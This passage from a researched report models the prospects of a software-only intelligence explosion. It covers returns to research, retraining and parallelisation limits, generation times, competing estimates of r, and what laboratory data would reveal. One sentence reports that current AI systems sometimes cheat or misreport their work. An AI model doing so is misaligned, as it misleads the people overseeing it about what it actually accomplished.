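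2. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last.
3. The growth rate is ten times as high after log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings, which they round up to 9.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent rate according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

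At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Two of the inputs probably make the 17-month figure too short. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, and lowering it to 0.6 while keeping r at about 1.39 gives about 37 months. The time used for the first doubling is also inconsistent with the exponents. In their language-model estimate, Ho and Whitfill assume that software improves about 3-fold a year, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. Using 7.6 months for the first doubling, with the original exponents, gives 29 months.

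Leaving out the initial speed-up has the opposite effect, and it may matter more. Chan and colleagues themselves estimate that a leading company would start with the equivalent of millions of researchers, and it is hard to see how progress could then begin at its present pace. If software progress began at 8 times today's pace, Davidson and Houlden's middle value, it would need to become only 25 per cent faster to reach ten times today's pace. With the exponents above, that would take less than one further doubling, or about two weeks. The 17 months are best read as the time that feedback alone would take.

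### Training runs that last months

Developers currently take about three months to train a leading model. If software doubled every 11 days, it would double about eight times during one training run. The AI systems doing the research would not become more capable until that run finished, except through better prompts, tools and inference methods, which could take effect immediately.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it. When training efficiency doubles, a developer can train a smarter model, or train an equally good one with half the compute in half the time. Suppose software normally has to double five times for research to go twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which takes a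 sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace requires about 20 per cent more software progress.

Retraining causes a proportionally greater delay when acceleration is very fast. If one doubling of software were otherwise enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings.

This analysis assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of a more sudden change, in which a 100-day training run produces the first fully automated researchers. Software progress is by then about ten times as fast as today. The developer uses half of its compute for research and half for continuous retraining. The table shows how long software takes to become infinite in the model:

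| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, after a 100-day run | Months with retraining, after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the last training run before the explosion took 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless developers have already shortened their training runs or can make large gains without retraining. His model omits gains of the latter kind, including more efficient inference and better post-training.

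Davidson and Houlden's version with retraining uses the milder analysis, in which training time falls in step with research time, so its results barely differ from the main model's and are little guide to what would happen if full automation came suddenly. The chance of ten years of progress in one year even rises by a percentage point. Under the same rule, when progress slows, developers can let training runs get longer and use the savings to improve their models.

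It is unclear how far training runs can shrink. Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold progress back. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly through post-training, but nobody knows how much progress is possible that way.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

Davidson's argument requires developers to finish training sooner, and more chips can't always achieve that, because some calculations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, reduces the time each sequence of calculations takes.

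In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) builds this into a growth model. Trammell is Epoch AI's head of economics, and the report summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He objects that the usual models set no limit on how much researchers can achieve by working at the same time. In the Jones law with λ at 0.6, a billion times as many researchers would work about 250,000 times as fast and finish a year's research in about two minutes. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

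He therefore adds "parallelization technology", which means whatever allows people or AI systems to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that manages teams of AI agents is one example. Useful research effort then equals whichever is smaller:

useful effort = min(research effort available, effort that current technology can coordinate)

After full automation, the outcome depends on how quickly the second quantity grows. If it grows at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard result holds, and r above 1 leads to an explosion. If it grows more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing it to keep rising.

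In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Past data can't settle whether an explosion would follow in that case. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers, and less often of ways to coordinate them, so the coordination limit would hardly show up in the records that analysts use to estimate r.

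AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and share code and records instantly. Trammell expects this to allow a large jump in useful research effort at first, but there would still be a limit, though a higher one. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make AI systems more varied than human teams. Individual systems could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding researchers.

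Trammell has a theory of the limit but has not measured how tight it is. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools increase that size.

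### The time for one trip round the loop

In the equations so far, every improvement takes effect at once. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative examines what changes if the feedback loop runs in steps. He calls the length of a step the generation time, which might be months for a new pre-trained model and seconds for a better scaffold around an existing model.

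Ord distinguishes two kinds of very fast growth. Super-exponential growth eventually outpaces every exponential. Singular growth, of which hyperbolic growth is one kind, reaches infinity at a finite date. In the usual equations the first always implies the second, so economists rarely separate them. Ord shows that they come apart once the loop takes time. If each generation improves AI by a finite amount, only infinitely many generations can make it infinitely good, and they all have to fit into a finite time:

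T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … must add up to a finite total

where T₁ is the first generation time, T₂ the second, and so on. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the total is finite. If generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, the total grows without limit, and singular growth is impossible however large each improvement is. The same is true if generation times can't fall below some minimum, such as a week. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely.

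Growth could be extremely fast even without a singularity. With r = 1.9 and p = 1 again, and a first doubling of one month, the doubling rule gives a singularity at 3.6 months. If each generation of AI researchers instead works for exactly one month before a better one replaces it, software is about 115 times as good after four months, 2,600 times after five and 700,000 times after six. With three-month generations, about the length of a training run now, it is 63 times as good after six months and about 20 million times after a year, provided r hasn't fallen by then. The generation time delays the explosion a great deal, but in these examples software would still approach its limits within about a year.

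Ord describes an explosion in four phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at the pace human researchers can manage. As AI takes over the research, generation times shrink and growth speeds up. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, if each generation improves AI by a constant proportion. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and growth levels off. Davidson and Houlden's main model differs in the third phase, because its doublings keep getting shorter while r is above 1.

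Ord suggests that an explosion might stall before it reaches the limit of intelligence itself, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Like Ho and Whitfill, he notes that recent models of an explosion often describe growing efficiency more than growing intelligence. A system with unlimited effective compute might still do badly at tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically.

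Ord also questions how much we can learn from an estimate of r. In the Jones law, if r is above 1 at one time, it is always above 1, but only because of the equation's particular form. In general, whether growth becomes singular depends on how AI progress responds at every level of ability, including levels nobody has reached. Ord still counts high returns over the observed range as limited evidence for an explosion, and low returns as limited evidence against one. His objection is strongest against forecasts of infinite growth, which few people make. It is weaker against forecasts for the next few doublings, because the law only has to hold approximately for that long.

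Ord wants governments to consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Companies already know how long these steps take, so the figures would be easier to collect than most of the data needed to estimate r. Generation times matter even if returns are too low for progress to accelerate. Ord argues that if AI made research ten times as fast but never sped it up further, it would still produce a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

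## Judging how likely it is

Forethought and Epoch AI can start from the same estimate of r and end up on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill published an estimate of 1.89 for language models through Epoch AI. Their correction for a fixed stock of chips lowers it to 0.62. Forethought's corrections to the same estimate give a range from 0.95 to 3.8, nearly all of it above 1.

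### One estimate, two answers

| Step | Forethought | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from past data | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Gains that multiply with training efficiency, such as better fine-tuning | × 1 to 2 | No change |
| New abilities | × 1 to 2 | No change |
| r before correcting for fixed chips | 1.89 to 7.6 | 1.89 |
| Fixed stock of chips | × 0.5 | × 0.33 |
| Result | 0.95 to 3.8 | 0.62 |

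Forethought's column applies the adjustments of Eth and Davidson, who halved their estimate of r to allow for fixed chips. They published before the 1.89 estimate existed, but they knew that Epoch AI's preliminary work put r for language models at least as high as for computer vision. Their ranges are rounded judgements, and treating them as multipliers makes them look more exact than they are.

The upward adjustments matter more here than the compute correction, though much of the argument between the two sides has been about compute. Without the upward adjustments, Forethought's halving would give an r of 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. With a single doubling for new abilities, Ho and Whitfill's calculation would give 1.25. Under Forethought's compute correction, r is above 1 if the upward adjustments multiply it by more than 1.06. Under Ho and Whitfill's, they must multiply it by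 more than about 1.6. The choice between the two corrections therefore affects whether r is above 1 only if the true multiplier is between 1.06 and 1.6.

Davidson gives two pieces of evidence on the multiplier. Experiments with toy models suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Multiplying Ho and Whitfill's 0.62 by these figures gives 1.06 and 1.56. Both are above the threshold, the first only barely, but neither toy models nor people closely resemble frontier AI systems doing research.

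Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had a corrected estimate of 0.9 from past growth rates, which assumed that a doubling of software efficiency was worth one doubling of research labour. After reading Davidson's figures, he thought two doublings more likely, which would raise his estimate to 1.8.

Another argument for a large multiplier concerns research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning a lot from each. The very best researchers may have ten times as much of it as researchers at the 90th percentile, though their brains and training are almost the same. If such small differences in brains and training can produce such a large difference in taste, people are probably far from the limits of the skill, and AI systems could become much better at it than any person. Greenblatt thought this plausible but gave it a modest weight, so that a doubling of efficiency would be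 equivalent to about 1.3 doublings of labour. On that argument alone, Ho and Whitfill's figure would rise only to 0.81.

Ho and Whitfill don't adjust for ability because they don't know which direction the adjustment should go. That makes the multiplier uncertain, but it isn't evidence that the multiplier is 1. Treating 0.62 as a best estimate assumes that it is, and Ho and Whitfill don't defend that assumption.

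### Where Epoch AI's doubt comes from

Epoch AI is cautious mainly because software progress may depend on better hardware, not because of its estimates of diminishing returns. In 2024, when it gave most weight to the chess value of 0.83, it still thought it very plausible that returns to software research exceed 1. Chips and software had improved at similarly fast rates, which suggested that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient. Similar growth rates are weak evidence of dependence, since the same rise in investment could have driven both. But if software progress does depend on better hardware, an r measured while chips were improving is too high for a world in which they don't improve.

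Epoch AI thought, however, that accelerating growth looked likely if research were automated and the stock of chips was also growing. Its disagreement with Forethought is therefore mostly about whether software alone could produce explosive growth.

Data is the other source of doubt. Ho and Whitfill thought an explosion could be less likely if data played a large role in past progress, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are. However, Chan and colleagues note that a system can instead learn from whether its own attempts succeed, and that this suits AI research because agents can quickly test a change to a training method. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. A shortage of data might therefore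 limit the range of things AI can do more than its ability to improve itself.

Efficiency gains in algorithms generally also support Forethought's view. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of many classes of algorithm in which the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28 per cent a year. Between 1970 and 2014, American programming jobs grew about 12-fold and computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold. Both correspond to roughly 7 per cent a year, so r would be about 4. Eth and Davidson rightly advise treating this estimate with great caution. Close to half of the classes hardly improved, so a slightly different selection could have moved the median close to zero. Most programmers also never try to improve a basic algorithm.

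### What people have concluded

| Source | Date | Verdict | Event and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Consistent with the data, which are not strong evidence for it | AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute |
| Greenblatt | Early 2025 | About 50 per cent, then about 60 | Software accelerates until it is more than 500 times ahead of its trend |
| Eth and Davidson | March 2025 | "At least decently likely" | Chips stay fixed from full automation onward, and society doesn't prevent it |
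| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | About 60 per cent | Progress accelerates after full automation |
| Ho and Whitfill | 2025 | Hard to rule out, though r falls below 1 with compute fixed | AI does all the research |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Possible, with no probability given | Software alone compresses years of progress into months or less |
| Tadepalli | October 2026 | Plausible but uncertain | Acceleration sustains itself with compute and human staff fixed |

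Nobody in the table considers a software-only explosion nearly certain or nearly impossible, and Eth and Davidson say they can't be confident either way. Most of the verdicts assume full automation, so to forecast an actual explosion, one would have to multiply them by the chance that AI takes over all of AI research and that nobody slows it down. Eth and Davidson assume that companies pursue their own short-term interests without coordinating, and they wrote partly in the hope of changing that.

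The estimates also describe different events, so two people could agree about every number and still give different probabilities. Greenblatt's version requires more than five years' worth of software progress beyond the trend, and it can happen while companies are buying more chips. In the discussion of Greenblatt's estimate, Davidson explained that he meant only that r would be above 1 when AI first fully automated the research. He thought the explosion might not last long even then.

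Software can also improve a great deal without its progress accelerating. In an earlier example, r is 0.7, p is 0.3 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes longer than the last, yet after a little under two years software is more than 500 times ahead of a trend of 3.5-fold growth a year. This example fails the r > 1 test, but someone worried about the amount of change would still count it as the outcome they feared.

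Eth and Davidson argue that an explosion is also more likely if full automation comes soon, because r must fall as software approaches its limits. By Davidson's rough estimate, if r starts at 1.7 and the limit is a ten-billion-fold improvement away, r falls by about 0.17 with each tenfold gain. At the conventional rate of one tenfold software gain about every two years, a four-year delay would lower r by about 0.34, which could matter a good deal for an estimate near 1.

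Chan and colleagues' paper is also Davidson and Eth's most recent joint statement. It describes an explosion as a coherent possibility that fits the existing evidence. For diminishing returns, it relies on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 but all fall below 1 when Ho and Whitfill correct for compute. Chan and colleagues don't apply this correction to r, and instead treat compute as a separate obstacle on which the evidence is mixed. A reader who sees only the main figures could easily be more confident in an explosion than Ho and Whitfill are.

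*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, is more sceptical. It accepts that AI models will become central to building their successors and that the next few years will bring destabilising changes. But it predicts that friction will keep the trend closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and compute to a problem brings more loss and repetition.

Human researchers also duplicate each other's work, and past data already include that loss. Under steady growth, the measured r is λ/β, and past duplication lowers r by lowering λ. The objection therefore makes an explosion less likely only if AI agents waste more effort than people did, or if the waste grows with the size of the workforce. Both are possible, and Trammell's coordination limit is a formal version of the second.

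Researchers disagree about how much duplication there is now. Davidson's median for λ was 0.4, and he reported that Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind Epoch AI's estimates, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. Greenblatt objected that with λ at 0.4, a thousand average researchers would achieve only as much as one of them working 16 times as fast, and he preferred about 0.55. But a lower value makes Greenblatt's own calculation more favourable to an explosion, because it implies that past hiring added less to research effort, so the same software progress came from less effort. If later gains make each AI researcher faster instead of adding more of them, replacing his original discount of 0.7 with 0.4 raises his result from 0.9 to 1.04.

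### Why 49 per cent of draws is not a 49 per cent chance

Tadepalli's simulation produced an explosion in 49 per cent of its draws, but he explicitly rejects reading that figure as a precise estimate of how likely an explosion is. He chose the ranges for the draws to span the published evidence, which is not a random sample of the possible values. If researchers had published one more low estimate of efficiency growth, the share would have fallen without any change in AI itself.

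He adds that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability, even if the model were exactly right. The data also describe past AI development, and the figures for efficiency and for research staff cover different periods.

The model's omissions matter at least as much. Halving his efficiency returns to allow for a shortage of experiment compute, as Eth and Davidson halve r, would cut the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56 per cent to roughly 8 per cent. This estimate assumes that his results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The model also leaves out better-than-human research taste, which would raise the share. A real probability would have to include the chance that each omission matters, which cannot be found by simulating the six inputs.

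The 49 per cent is better read as a sign that the central estimates are very close to the threshold. In Tadepalli's model, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion. A 10 per cent change in any important input could change the central answer, and most of the inputs are uncertain by much more than that.

### What the laboratories have recorded

AI companies now have some experience of the feedback loop. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. By August, AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. OpenAI reports using code-running agents to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or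 generating research ideas.

The companies' own conclusions are more restrained. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that delegating development to AI is speeding up the company's work. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says that Anthropic has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. It also says the trend depends on having "enough compute", so Anthropic's expectation is not about software alone.

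AI can write a large share of the code and still speed up research only a little. Suppose that writing code takes a quarter of a researcher's time and AI does 80 per cent of that work. The researcher gets back a fifth of the working day, and research speeds up by at most 25 per cent if everything else takes as long as before. Checking the code would use up some of the time saved. Chan and colleagues also warn that good benchmark results don't always bring real gains in productivity, and that today's systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work.

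The 26 per cent figure is more informative, because Anthropic weighted the tasks by staff time. Under Tadepalli's formula for the ceiling set by human work, if AI could do 26 per cent of the tasks in unlimited quantity, research effort could rise to 1.35 times its level without AI if tasks can't replace one another, or to about 2.2 times with his central value for σ. With λ at 0.6, progress would then be at most 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because the formula leaves out AI's help with tasks that people still lead. Even so, automating a quarter of the work gives no reason to expect an explosion, whatever r is.

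*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* directly examined whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems could speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the productivity gains from AI had not reached the necessary threshold by July 2026, but gains from newer systems were probably approaching it.

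Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote that paper, said in a note for METR (2026) that different definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion. Anthropic's definition concerns who does the research, while theirs concerns the pace of progress. A laboratory with no human researchers and an r of 0.7 would meet Anthropic's definition even though its progress would slow down. If returns were high enough, progress could also become self-sustaining while people still did some of the research.

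The equations from earlier sections show how high. Hold the number of people and the stock of chips constant, so that effort grows only because better software gets more work out of the AI researchers. If S_AI is their share of research spending, and the company divides its budget well, a 1 per cent improvement in software raises total effort by S_AI per cent. Around the current level of software, the Jones law becomes

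growth rate of A = constant × A^(S_AI · λ − β)

and progress accelerates only if

S_AI · r > 1

With r at 1.89, AI researchers must account for more than 53 per cent of the contribution to research. That threshold falls to a third if r is 3, and no share is enough if r is 1 or below. At full automation, if experiments account for 0.67 of the contribution, AI researchers' share (S_AI) can't exceed 0.33, and the formula gives Ho and Whitfill's condition that r must be above 3. The formula leaves out the extra effort that comes when better software takes over new tasks, so it somewhat understates the feedback while automation is still spreading.

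Both sides should therefore expect weak feedback today. If S_AI is 10 per cent, its product with r is 0.19 for an r of 1.89 and 0.06 for an r of 0.62. Neither product is high enough for self-sustaining acceleration, so the absence of such acceleration in 2026 is very weak evidence about which r is right. The 26 per cent figure can't be used as S_AI, because it weights tasks by the time people used to spend on them, and AI may do those tasks so cheaply that more of the same work would add almost nothing.

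### Why a faster laboratory does not reveal r

If a laboratory introduces new AI agents and its software starts to improve twice as fast, the size of that immediate jump depends on λ and on how much research the agents add. With λ at 0.6, doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times the effort. The jump doesn't prove that returns are high, because idea difficulty, β, has not yet had any effect, and r can't be calculated without it.

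β becomes visible only as software improves further. If λ is 0.6 and r is 1.9, then β is 0.32, and with no more growth in effort, each doubling of software lowers the pace by 20 per cent. If r is 0.7, β is 0.86 and each doubling lowers the pace by 45 per cent. Both laboratories would report the same initial speed-up. An observer would have to watch what happened next, while keeping track of how much effort the agents were adding.

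That takes time. In the Jones law, the growth rate of software itself changes at the rate

λ · (growth of effort) − β · (growth of software)

Suppose that effort had been growing by 1.1 log points a year and AI raises this to 1.6. The growth rate of software then moves towards a new steady level of r × 1.6. With λ at 0.6, about half of the remaining gap closes every nine months. Dividing software growth by effort growth in the first few months would therefore underestimate r. Anthropic's series on the share of work done by AI covers only five months, and effort has probably not grown steadily during that time.

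The January 2026 LessWrong post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* describes shorter doubling times in AI research at major laboratories as the most immediate sign of high returns, but notes that faster growth in experiment compute could also shorten them. A laboratory that doubled its chips and its agents at the same time would learn little about what the agents could do without the extra chips.

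To measure r properly, researchers would need to track staff, experiment compute, research done by AI systems, and the compute needed to train and run a system at a fixed level of ability near the frontier. These figures would have to cover the same period and be frequent, perhaps monthly, and the inputs would sometimes have to change independently of each other. A year in which a laboratory ran ten times as many agents with hardly any extra compute for experiments would be more informative than several years in which all the inputs grew together.

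In their proposals for reporting, Chan and colleagues draw a related distinction between data for assessing whether an explosion is likely, such as how companies divide their research spending, and data for detecting that one has begun, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. Anthropic's 26 per cent figure is data of the second kind. Companies already publish some of these indicators voluntarily, but Chan and colleagues describe the coverage as incomplete and uneven.

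### Observations that would change the estimate

According to the LessWrong post, the most persuasive evidence for a software-only intelligence explosion would be positive feedback from research labour, followed closely by evidence that compute is not a bottleneck. With positive feedback, software doubling times would keep getting shorter even though growth in chips and staff did not speed up. One short burst wouldn't be enough. If doubling times got longer while the AI workforce was growing quickly, that would be good evidence against an explosion.

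For compute, we can estimate roughly which trial results would matter. In a Cobb-Douglas model with r at 1.89 and no upward adjustment, the threshold falls at a compute weight of 0.47. At that weight, researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would work about 3 times as slowly. Greenblatt guessed 2.5 times, which would leave r at 1.13. Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 implies 4.7 times, which gives their r of 0.62. A measured slowdown of 1.5 times would favour Forethought and one of 6 times would favour Epoch AI, but a trial on current projects couldn't rule out compute becoming a tighter limit once labour had grown a thousandfold.

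A similar test could settle more of the dispute about ability. A laboratory could give two generations of models the same amount of compute to run on and compare how much useful research each produced. It would also need to separate the improvement due to software from that due to a larger training run. If each doubling of training efficiency brought more than about 1.6 doublings of research output, r would stay above 1 even after Ho and Whitfill's full correction, but with only 1.2 doublings it would fall below 1. This is probably the most neglected of the useful measurements, given how much of the gap between 0.62 and 3.8 depends on it.

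Other evidence would deserve less weight. A new benchmark record, or a rise in the share of code that AI writes, would mean that automation is closer but not that returns are higher. A major algorithm found with little compute would be more relevant, especially if it worked at the largest scale, where many promising ideas fail. Even then, one would have to know how many similar ideas had failed. An algorithm's importance may also take years to become clear, as the Transformer's did.

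Evidence about later stages will be harder to get. The LessWrong post concedes that today's rate of progress is weak evidence of how hard it will be to find more advanced ideas that nobody has yet looked for. An explosion could start with r above 1 and stall before AI became far more capable than people.

One reader of the post went further and argued that human research is the wrong thing to study. The reader thought a software-only explosion would depend on some mental resource that people can hardly increase but AI systems can, such as the ability to develop a thousand years' worth of theory without experiments. Returns to human labour would then be no guide to whether an explosion will happen, and if one generation of AI failed to start one, the next still might. The author replied that the first automated researchers would probably resemble a large human workforce, so low returns now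 would at least make an early explosion less likely. That seems right for the first few doublings, which are the ones r was estimated to predict. The reader's scenario remains possible, but no present observation could count against it, so it gives little reason to raise the probability.

The author expected to see some useful evidence within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. Outsiders are less certain to see this evidence, because companies in a race may keep their progress secret and existing transparency laws mostly don't require them to disclose it.
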